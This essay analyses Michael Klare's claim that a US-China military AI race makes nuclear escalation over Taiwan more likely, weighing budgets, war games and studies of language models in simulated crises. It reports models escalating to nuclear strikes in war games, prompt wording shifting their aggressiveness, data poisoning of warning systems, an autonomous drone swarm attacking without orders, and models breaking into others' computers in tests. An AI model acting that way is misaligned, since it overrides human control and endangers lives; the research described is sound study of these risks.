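# Michael Klare on the US-China military AI race and the risk of nuclear escalation

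## Klare's claim that the US, China and Russia are in a military AI race

Michael T. Klare, an American scholar of peace and security studies, has argued since 2018 that the United States, China and Russia are racing to put artificial intelligence into their armed forces. He thinks the race makes a conventional war between them, especially one over Taiwan, more likely to turn nuclear without anyone intending it, and he wants the rivals to negotiate limits. According to his profile at the Forum on the Arms Trade, *Michael Klare*, he taught peace and world security studies for 33 years in a professorship shared by four Massachusetts colleges and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He is now defense correspondent of *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, and a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association in Washington, which published his report on new weapons and nuclear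 stability in 2023. He also writes for the website TomDispatch and the association's journal, *Arms Control Today*. Most of this work is journalism and advocacy for general readers, and he rarely defines "arms race".

### The basic terms

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from a program that picks out tanks in drone video to one that proposes a plan of attack to a general. Software that analyzes data and offers commanders options, but leaves the choice to them, is called a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Narrow versions of such weapons have existed for decades. Paul Scharre gave the example of a warship's air defenses in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington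 think tank. Once the warship's crew switches on the automatic mode, the system finds incoming missiles and shoots them down, because people would be too slow.

Nuclear command and control (NC3, when communications are included) means the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An arms race usually means that each side builds up its weapons because it fears the other's build-up. Some scholars want a stricter definition, and much of the disagreement over Klare's claim is about which definition to use.

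Escalation happens when a conflict crosses a line that at least one side thinks important. It can be deliberate, as when Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because it hoped to strangle the British economy. It can be accidental, as in August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake, the British raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz. It can also be inadvertent, when a deliberate act has an effect that the actor did not foresee. In 1950, United Nations forces drove north into North Korea after their commanders dismissed the chance that China would intervene, which it did. Klare worries mostly about inadvertent escalation, though a false alarm from a faulty algorithm would be closer to an accident.

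### Three articles, 2018 to 2024

Klare stated flatly in *Alexa, Send Nukes* (December 2018) that an "arms race in AI" was "now underway" among the US, China, Russia and several smaller powers. He compared it to the battleship race before 1914 and the nuclear race of the Cold War. His evidence came from Washington, where Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, had told Congress that the Pentagon must invest more in autonomous systems and AI. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had praised what AI could do for command in places "where speed is of the essence". The Pentagon was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI research, a modest sum by its standards.

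Klare gives two motives for the race. The first is speed. On a battlefield full of precise weapons, whoever fires first is more likely to survive, and machines fire faster than people do. The second is fear of a rival, which could lead a country to abandon its own limits on what machines may do. Klare's best evidence for this is what Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre in 2016. Work said the United States would not give a machine the authority to kill, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete.

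By July 2023, in *The Future of AI Is War* (2023), Klare had shifted his attention from weapons to command. He wrote of "robot generals", meaning automated systems that would tell troops when and whom to attack, and this time he had programs and sums to point to:

- The Air Force had asked for $231 million in its 2023 budget for the Advanced Battle Management System, a network of sensors and computers that gives pilots and ground forces a menu of attack options.
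- The Pentagon had asked for $1.4 billion in 2024 for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which is to link all US forces in one such network, and $1.8 billion for other military AI research.
- In an Army test in August 2020, sensors in Arizona tracked a simulated enemy, computers in Washington state processed the data, and the computers sent firing instructions back to artillery in Arizona. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported that the sequence "supposedly" took under 20 seconds.
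- The Navy had its own counterpart, Project Overmatch, and kept nearly all of it secret.

Klare quotes a Congressional Research Service description of JADC2 in which the system supports a commander's decision by recommending a weapon. He predicts that such systems will move from recommending to ordering, but the Arizona test is about the only evidence in the article of a machine doing so, and it was an exercise. His claim that conventional and nuclear systems will connect is better supported, since General John Hyten, Selva's successor, called JADC2 and NC3 "intertwined" in 2020. However, Klare also asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's AI center, about AI in nuclear command in 2019. Shanahan replied that no one was more enthusiastic about military AI than he was, but that this was the one area where he paused.

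In March 2024 Klare was one of about 20 journalists who visited Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, at the military's invitation during an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 4. In *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) he describes a giant floor screen on which "red" forces pushed across the western Pacific and "blue" forces drove them back. Red was a "near-peer adversary", a term that usually stands for China. The first Project Convergence, in 2020, had involved 500 Army personnel; this one had 4,000 participants from the US and six allied countries. The aim was to let any sensor pass a target to any weapon, whichever service or ally owned them. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, the deputy head of the Army's modernization command, told the reporters that this had worked and that the use of unmanned systems had increased tenfold since the previous exercise.

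The article also covers Replicator, a program to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous drones. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks justified the program by citing China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more people". Congress had provided $200 million for it and another $500 million was promised. Klare expected billions to follow.

The third motive, money, is new in 2024. Young firms such as Anduril and Palantir were lending their products to military exercises in the hope of long-term contracts. Klare cites a *New York Times* count of at least 50 former defense and national security officials who had gone to work for venture capital and private equity firms with defense interests. He expected these firms to push Congress toward higher military spending and to feed hostility to China. He also became convinced that human control was "diminishing rapidly", despite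 Hicks's assurances that people would stay in the loop. That impression rests largely on press briefings and demonstrations, which are decent evidence of the officers' enthusiasm but rather weak evidence of how much control anyone had given up.

### What he has on China and Russia

Klare's three articles offer much more evidence about the United States than about China. On the United States, he cites budget lines, on-the-record statements by generals, a timed field test and his own visit. On China, the 2018 article cites a line from the Congressional Research Service that Beijing is investing heavily in AI and its military uses. The 2023 article draws on the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military to add a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which AI-enabled networks would find weak points in US forces for precision strikes. In the 2024 article, China appears as a red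 force on an American screen.

Klare says less about Russia than about the US and China. In 2018 he described it as "rushing" to develop AI without the technical base of the other two. In 2023 he pointed to the National Defense Control Center, a command post that opened in Moscow in 2014 to gather information and advise senior officers, but nothing in his description of it requires AI. The 2024 article does not discuss Russia.

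Klare acknowledged in 2023 that "not much is known", at least from public sources, about Russian and Chinese efforts to automate command. Secrecy is a fair explanation, because Washington publishes its budget requests in more detail than Beijing and Moscow do. But a race also requires each side to react to the other. In his 2018 article, Klare says that Pentagon officials regularly cite Chinese advances when they ask for money, but he is guessing when he adds that Chinese and Russian officers "undoubtedly" cite American ones. If Pentagon officials talk up China to win funds, a Pentagon report is also not an ideal source on what China is doing.

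Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026, adds a little later evidence. He notes that China showed armed four-legged "robot wolves" at an exercise in 2025, and that Russian and Ukrainian forces have reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances. So China and Russia are both putting AI into weapons, but Russia's obvious motive is the war in Ukraine, which has little to do with keeping up with the US military.

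### "Clearly not an arms race"

Scharre, whom Klare cites with approval in both 2018 and 2023, rejects the word "race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that military spending on it is too small to count as an arms race. He borrows a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved "arms race" for rivals whose military budgets grow abnormally fast at the same time and because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. For comparison, Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon put about $5 billion into AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget.

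He still held this view when he spoke to Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's interviewer, in October 2025. Rounding the share to about 1%, he said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He called it an "adoption competition" instead. American AI companies might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the companies, perhaps ten. He therefore thought the lead mattered little compared with which military learned to use the technology well.

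Six months later, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that had absorbed Replicator, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is nearly 4% of a total request of $1.45 trillion, so the 1% figure appears outdated. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists $102.5 billion, or 7% of the total, under the broader heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

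Drones are not the same as AI, though. Natalie Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the drone money: $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to counter them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". That last item is 0.3% of the full request. Some of the rest surely pays for AI too, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much, and Scharre doubts that anyone inside it can.

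The evidence is equally mixed on Wallace's growth test, which requires two countries' budgets to surge together. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts the whole request at 42% more than the current year's budget, far above Wallace's threshold. But this is one country's request for one year, and much of it is for things like critical minerals and munitions.

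Congress might also not grant the request. All but $1 billion of the drone group's money depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority, and leading Republican appropriators had discouraged the idea by the summer. Adam Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complained that a separate emergency request of $87.6 billion held no dedicated money for AI software either. Lackey has a stake because his company sells such software, but Scharre would predict the gap he describes, in which leaders call AI urgent but spend the money on other things. However, the Pentagon said in June that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drones if the bill failed, according to Kristen Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. "Not even a priority" therefore no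 longer seems right. Scharre is probably still right on the strict definition, though his case is weaker than it was in 2025.

### What the argument needs

This matters less to Klare's argument than one might expect, because the danger he describes comes from commanders who trust fast, poorly tested machines for fear that the other side's will be faster. That could happen even if a military spent only 1% of its budget on AI. Scharre disagrees with Klare about terminology but agrees with him about most of the danger. In 2021 he warned of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep pace with the other until events move too fast for humans to control. He also warned that militaries might skimp on tests to field AI first, and gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard,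 which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

Klare's argument does depend on fear and haste on more than one side. On the American side, haste is now close to official policy. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, has said that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the whole national security establishment to speed up its adoption of AI. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of November 30, obtained by Brandi Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the command until October 1, 2027 to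 reach initial operating capability. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

Klare's third motive fits poorly with the first two. Wallace excluded build-ups that come from domestic pressure, which includes pressure from firms seeking contracts. To the extent that Anduril's and Palantir's sales efforts explain American spending, that spending would continue even if China stopped competing.

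The most direct testimony about fear on the Chinese side comes from Scharre, who has talked with serving and former Chinese officers. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington say Beijing will automate more readily because it distrusts its own people, but that he does not hear this from the officers. They were wary of AI's mistakes and wanted humans supervising it, "above the loop" in the Chinese phrase. Scharre worried that the Chinese military might field systems with high failure rates because it feels behind the United States, particularly if Xi Jinping ordered it to.

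## How Klare thinks AI could turn a war over Taiwan nuclear

In three articles for *The Nation* between October 2021 and April 2023, Klare first argued that a war over Taiwan could go nuclear. He based the argument on the island's politics and on the ships, aircraft and missiles that the United States and China already had, and did not mention AI in any of the articles.

### Taiwan without AI

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing regards it as Chinese territory. Since the late 1970s Washington has acknowledged the Chinese view that there is only one China, while selling Taiwan arms and declining to say whether it would fight for the island. In *Dangerous Brinkmanship Over Taiwan*, Klare (2021) thought this arrangement was breaking down, and he compared Taiwan to Berlin in the Cold War. Both militaries were staging shows of force. A tally he helped keep listed 50 in the western Pacific since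 January, 30 by the United States and 20 by China. Over four days that October, about 150 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air-defense zone, while two American carriers and a British one exercised near Okinawa with 200 aircraft between them.

Klare feared that a collision would start the shooting. He also pointed out that China's H-6 bombers and American B-52s can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Neither side can be sure which kind the other's bombers are carrying, so each has a reason to put its own nuclear forces on alert.

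A year later, in The Nation's *Could the Fight Over Taiwan Trigger Nuclear War?*, he explained why the fighting might not stay conventional. Pentagon planners had come to see Taiwan as part of the "first island chain", the line from Japan to Indonesia behind which they hope to hold the Chinese navy, so Washington had more reason to fight for it than before. Both militaries had also built their forces to win fast. China would fire hundreds of ballistic missiles at American ships and bases, and the United States would hit Chinese ports, air bases, radar stations and command centers. One side could soon lose its carriers, or its ability to fight at all. Klare wrote that "no one can say for sure" whether its leaders would accept that without turning to nuclear weapons. The two countries also had no talks where they could look for a way out, because China had broken them off in August after Nancy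 Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

In April 2023, Klare offered something closer to evidence. *A US-China War Over Taiwan?*, published in The Nation, compared war games that two Washington think tanks had run the year before. In both, China invades, the United States and Japan come to Taiwan's aid, and the invasion fails after terrible losses. In the version by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the allies lose dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers are captured. In the version by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the war reaches a stalemate after the first weeks. The team playing China then attacks American bases in Hawaii with conventional weapons and, when that changes little, detonates a nuclear weapon off the Hawaiian coast as a warning. The game ended there. Klare adds that an American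 president who had just lost two carriers might do the same.

CNAS played its game with the NBC program *Meet the Press*, and CNAS's *A Fight Over Taiwan Could Go Nuclear* (2022) concluded that it showed "just how quickly" such a war could escalate. The CSIS rules forbade nuclear weapons, so the nuclear result comes only from the CNAS game, in which experts in Washington guessed at what Chinese leaders would do. That is weak evidence for a forecast, but it does show that people who know the subject can reason their way to a nuclear detonation without help from AI.

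Klare thought in March 2023 that it was "absolutely reasonable" to conclude that China was unlikely to invade Taiwan, according to the summary of another article on The Nation's *Taiwan* page. His claim is about what would follow if China did invade.

### Less time to decide

Two months before the article on war games, Klare (2023) examined AI and nuclear risk among the great powers in general in *Assessing the Dangers*. He argues that armed forces are turning to AI partly because missiles have become faster. During the Cold War, American warning systems gave leaders as much as 30 minutes to check a report of incoming intercontinental missiles. False alarms were common, and Klare credits this extra time with preventing a catastrophe. Some newer missiles can arrive in five minutes and can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and their likely targets are radars and command posts. Sensors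 also send commanders more data than anyone can read. The armed forces therefore use decision-support systems such as JADC2, which gives commanders a menu of responses.

Klare expects commanders to rely on the options that software gives them. In a test in September 2020, the Air Force's software interpreted data on a mock cruise missile, picked a response and directed a howitzer to fire. "Machine-to-machine, it's easy; human-to-human, impossible," said Will Roper, the project's chief acquisition officer. Like Hyten, Admiral Chas Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, expected the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control system (JADC2) to connect with nuclear command. He told the Senate in March 2022 that the two systems "have to be overlapped to a great extent". Software that follows a conventional battle could then automatically pass its findings to the people who judge whether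 a nuclear attack is coming, and they might raise the alert level in response.

Klare doubts that software can judge intent. If enemy troops suddenly move, an analyst can use a sense of the political situation to guess whether they are about to attack or just rotating, but a program may classify the movement as preparation for an attack. People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment (automation bias). Klare's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an electronic warning of an American missile attack in September 1983. Petrov waited, then told his superiors he believed the warning was a computer error, which it was.

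If both sides install such systems, they could start what Scharre calls a "flash war". One country's software would misread the other's moves as preparations to attack and trigger preparations of its own, which would look just as threatening to the other side. Klare compares this to a crash in which competing trading algorithms trigger each other. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about a tenth of its value in minutes.

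Klare's scenario is a forecast, and parts of it do not depend on AI. The time pressure comes from missiles and cyberattacks. Klare also thinks the "firebreak" between conventional and nuclear war has narrowed partly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the development of low-yield nuclear warheads. Petrov's false alarm came from a 1983 computer. AI does give leaders a reason to have software sift the evidence, which is the part of the job that Petrov did well. A flash war would also require China to have comparable software. Klare cites the China scholar Fiona Cunningham, who found that China began automating the command of its nuclear missiles in the late 1990s but generally lagged behind the United States.

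### Drone swarms and the losing side

That autumn, in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*, Klare (2023) returned to the two war games and added drones. He assumes that in a war over Taiwan, China and the United States would bring roughly equal forces, combining crewed ships and aircraft with large numbers of AI-governed machines. China was already flying advanced drones in large maneuvers around Taiwan, and the Pentagon reported that Chinese developers were working on swarms.

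In Klare's account, traditional weapons strike first, and drone swarms then attack whatever is left. Many drones are lost, but enough survive to wreck the remaining formations. Human commanders soon can't keep track of so many machines. As losses mount, each side sees catastrophic defeat coming closer and grows more tempted to use nuclear weapons.

This is the least convincing of Klare's mechanisms. He acknowledges that neither war game specifically covered autonomous weapons, so the step he adds is his own guess. He also thinks a swift, one-sided victory is unlikely, which fits poorly with the idea that swarms would suddenly leave one side facing ruin. Drones might even lessen the shock of losses, since a president can accept losing a thousand cheap machines more easily than one carrier with its crew. American drones were also slow to arrive. The Navy had been paying for a very large underwater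 drone since 2019 and had not received a finished one.

Even if Klare is right about the scale of the losses, the final step is the same as in the CNAS game, where a leader who is losing deliberately chooses to use a nuclear weapon. Klare usually warns of inadvertent escalation instead.

### A strike on the wrong target

Klare and Xiaodon Liang, a policy analyst at the Arms Control Association, focus mainly on inadvertent escalation in the association's brief *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024). They argue that keeping a person in charge of the final nuclear decision does not remove several dangers, because AI can mislead that person or start the crisis. The first danger they discuss is entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors or communications, so a strike on one can look like a strike on the other. They think some entanglement is unavoidable, since nuclear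 missions need conventional support.

Their example has two unnamed nuclear powers at the start of a war. One uses AI software to help plan a limited strike on the other's conventional forces, but because of bad code or bad data, the plan gives too little weight to the risk of hitting nuclear command. As an illustration, it might go like this in a war over Taiwan.

Suppose Chinese missiles are hitting American air bases in Japan, and an American commander uses planning software to find the smallest set of strikes that would stop them. The program ranks targets by how far each would cut Chinese missile fire, and a communications center comes out near the top. The database lists the center as conventional because nobody recorded that it also carries orders to a brigade of nuclear launchers. A staff officer has an hour to review a target that might take days in peacetime, and she approves the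 plan because it looks thorough. Missiles destroy the center while reconnaissance drones circle nearby, looking for launchers on the move.

Officers in Beijing, who can't see this reasoning, know only that they have lost contact with part of their nuclear force and that American drones are flying over it. An attempt to disarm China would start in much the same way. If they wait, they may lose their nuclear launchers, so they scatter them and raise the alert. American satellites detect the launchers leaving their bases, and Washington has to guess what Beijing intends.

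China is a plausible setting for this scenario. The political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, notes that China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces and that American planners favor strikes on an enemy's command systems. But very little of the scenario requires AI. A human planner with the same faulty database could pick the same target, and Beijing would misread the attack either way. Klare and Liang grant that the software might weigh options faster and more thoroughly than a staff could. If so, it might catch a shared link that a tired officer would miss. They worry most about autonomous weapons carrying out a plan written largely by software, because each set of overseers may then assume that the other has checked for nuclear targets.

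### Finding the weapons meant to survive

AI matters more to Klare and Liang's argument about second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a country expects to survive a first attack and use in reply. A country that trusts these weapons to survive can wait in a crisis. Some analysts have speculated that swarms of underwater drones, placed in narrow sea passages, could follow an enemy's missile submarines. Klare and Liang doubt this will happen soon. The necessary sensors, such as laser ranging and instruments that detect magnetic disturbances, are still immature, and navies would have to master them before submarines could no longer hide in the oceans.

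They expect trouble earlier on land. An attacker hunting a missile launcher that moves by road has to watch a huge area in real time and learn the launcher's routines. Several swarms of reconnaissance drones could watch the area, and algorithms could combine their results with radar, satellite and electronic data. Human analysts could not do that quickly enough, so AI would increase this danger.

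According to the Arms Control Association brief, if one country shows in an exercise or a regional war that its swarms can find and destroy mobile launchers, a rival that depends on such launchers may put more warheads on missiles that it can fire on warning, before an attack lands. The brief adds that in a crisis, even unarmed drones deep inside a country's air defenses would alarm its commanders, who might mistake them for strike aircraft. And if a mechanical or software fault caused a drone to damage a launcher, the launcher's owner might take the damage for the start of a large attack.

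Johnson adds that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether such weapons would work than on whether the other side thinks they would. The point about submarines is therefore less reassuring, because Chinese commanders who believed the United States could track their submarines would have the same reason to fire early as if it could. Johnson found that Chinese analysts already tended to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections.

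### Faulty and poisoned data

The last danger in the brief comes from how developers train AI. An algorithm learns from examples, and there are none of a modern nuclear war, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulations. Klare and Liang imagine a system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It may become "overfitted", meaning it has learned quirks of the simulations that mean nothing in reality. It might then report a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, as the start of an all-out attack.

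The team playing China in the CNAS game chose a demonstration of that kind. The team meant it as a signal to stop, which would work only if the other side understood it. A bad warning algorithm could turn this already extremely dangerous gesture into the start of a general nuclear war.

An enemy could also corrupt the training data on purpose, which engineers call data poisoning. The corrupted system could then produce a false warning or a bad set of options during a crisis. Klare and Liang also warn that a government that believes it has poisoned its enemy's systems may become overconfident and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

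Unlike the loser's temptation or the mistaken strike, these failures can happen only if a government has put a learning algorithm into its nuclear warning system and believes its output. In 2021 Johnson wrote that states had not yet built AI into nuclear targeting, command or launch. Three years later Klare and Liang wrote that the major powers were installing AI-based analysis and decision support in their nuclear command systems. The main program they describe, the successor to JADC2, includes integration with nuclear command "where appropriate" as a line of work, which is well short of having an algorithm decide whether an attack is real.

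### Johnson's model and his two wars

Johnson's 2021 article is the closest academic counterpart to Klare's argument. He starts from Barry Posen, a political scientist who in 1991 named three main causes of inadvertent escalation, all of them older than military AI:

- In a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures look like a threat to another. Johnson thinks AI sharpens this because conventional weapons that can find nuclear forces look like tools for a first strike, whatever their owner intends.
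- The fog of war is the confusion of battle. AI can thicken it by speeding up events and by giving governments and other groups better tools for disinformation, a danger to which Klare gives much less space.
- Offensive doctrine leads a military to strike early at radars and command centers. AI makes such strikes more precise and so more tempting.

Johnson also supports Klare's view of the losing side. He draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose Taiwan might therefore take bigger risks than their military position justified.

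He says more than Klare does about how AI could help. Better warning software might let Beijing tell whether an incoming attack was nuclear or conventional, and so prevent the misreading that Klare fears. It might also reduce false alarms, particularly in countries without the satellites and radars that the United States and Russia have. Whether AI calms or worsens a crisis would then depend on how well the software works and how much its users trust it, which cannot be worked out from theory.

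*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) turns the theory into two short stories set in 2030 to show how a small fight could get out of hand. The paradox is that nuclear weapons may deter all-out war yet encourage smaller fights, because each side trusts the other not to go further. Johnson thinks that trust is misplaced.

In one scenario, the American and Chinese governments have both rushed AI advisers into service before they finished testing them. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese robot vessel and sinks it. A flood of fake reports and cyberattacks follows, and nuclear launchers start to move on the mainland. At 7:20 the American system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber through the strait. The Chinese system detects a rise in American military communications, warns of an attack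 and at 7:45 advises a limited conventional strike on targets such as Guam. Chinese leaders approve it. At 7:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and millions die. People authorize the attacks, and nobody uses a fully autonomous weapon.

The other story begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones, out of contact with its controllers, attacks an American carrier without orders. In response, the Pentagon sends a bomber with drone escorts to attack the Yulin naval base on Hainan Island, where China bases its missile submarines. Beijing concludes that the Americans are targeting its nuclear deterrent. It launches conventional strikes on American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii.

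Johnson says that the stories are illustrations of an argument, not predictions, and he admits that nobody can prove such hypotheses wrong. Their outcomes also depend heavily on his assumptions. The quick war happens because he assumes that both countries have put AI that makes strategic decisions into their nuclear command networks. The stories therefore cannot count as independent support for Klare, but they help show what danger remains without AI.

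Without AI, the 85-minute war probably would not happen. The collision at sea, the alarming movements and the bomber flight would remain, but Klare described similar events in 2021 and 2022, and neither year ended in war. The two AI advisers matter because they leave no time for anyone to telephone the other side. The invasion story would hardly change without AI. China could attack the carrier with ordinary missiles, American officers could choose to bomb Yulin without any software, and Beijing would have the same reason to fear for its submarines.

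## Whether AI advice pushes crises toward war: the evidence to 2026

Johnson's 85-minute war depends on his assumption that two AI advisers would recommend attacking instead of waiting. Since 2024, researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, behave in simulated crises. Klare cites such tests as a reason to keep people in charge of every step of a nuclear decision, though the results are more mixed than he suggests.

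### From weapons to chatbots

In *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, Klare (2025) extended his account of the race from weapons to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In July 2025, President Trump had released an AI Action Plan and declared that America would win the AI race. Klare compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, who kept working on the atomic bomb in 1945 after the defeat of Germany, the enemy that had prompted the project. Klare expected rivals to match American progress fairly soon and probably for less money, so the race would bring danger without a lasting lead. He mentioned unintended nuclear war only in passing, as one of the catastrophes that computer scientists fear from superintelligent AI, and did not explain how it would start.

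Five months later, in *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) identified nuclear operations as the use of AI "deserving of our greatest concern". He pointed to an exchange during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic had then refused to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the company would also object to Claude's use in nuclear operations, such as shooting down enemy missiles. The chief executive reportedly said it would not. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command system at an estimated cost of $154 billion over ten years. Klare expects AI to track incoming missiles and then generate possible responses, from a limited counterstrike to full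 retaliation.

Klare also writes that AI is entering "every aspect" of nuclear command, but he supports this only in part. His example is missile defense, and for the rest he relies on what he can gather from unclassified sources. His next claim, which is easier to check, is that Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama have all favored escalation in war games, including "the precipitous use of nuclear weapons".

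Klare (2026) went further that September in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, describing superintelligent AI as having "its own aspirations and preferences". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Since 2018 Klare had described the danger of software failing at its assigned job, such as a warning system mistaking a troop rotation for an attack. He now also fears systems that achieve goals nobody gave them. The war games provide evidence mainly about the older fear.

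### An early test and a cheap remedy

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated 14 days of diplomacy and conflict among eight imaginary countries, all played by copies of a single model. The researchers tried five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day, each copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

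All five models in this study escalated in some form, often suddenly, and the countries tended to arm against each other. Klare is therefore right that the Claude, ChatGPT and Llama of the time all tended to escalate, but nuclear attacks were rare.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because its lack of safety training should make it hard to restrain. Without intervention, its average escalation score was 6.37 per country. They then added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting. The score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks, of which there had been roughly six in ten games, stopped. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, also cut the score by up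 to 48%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that. And if 50 words can make a model's advice less aggressive, different wording can presumably make it more aggressive, and a frightened staff officer might write that wording in a real crisis.

### Models against experts

Escalation by AI models in a war game means little unless people escalate less in the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, using a crisis close to the one Klare fears. They recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president in a scenario set in 2026. A US carrier group faces a mass of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommend when to fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever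 the teams advise, the second move begins after the president has used the weapon and it has misfired, causing Chinese casualties. The teams then plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o later played the same game in separate simulations.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. But the models' choices were not always more aggressive. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon do the targeting. The differences in the second move showed no clear pattern.

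The models had stranger failings than aggression. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order of importance. The discussions that the models wrote for their imaginary advisers had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", whereas a real meeting of advisers is useful partly because somebody objects. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

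### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

The most alarming numbers come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the declared intention.

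In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally making a move more escalatory than the player intended. No model ever picked any of the eight options that were concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

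The 95% is the share of games, not decisions, that included a tactical nuclear strike by either side, and games averaged about 16 turns. The rules also rewarded escalation, which matters even more. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side could win with an all-out nuclear strike, provided that the other did not launch one in the same turn. In reality, countries keep second-strike forces to prevent such a victory. GPT-5.2, which mostly held back when it had no deadline, lost every game without one against the other two models. The models' readiness to use nuclear weapons is still worrying, but no president faces rules like these.

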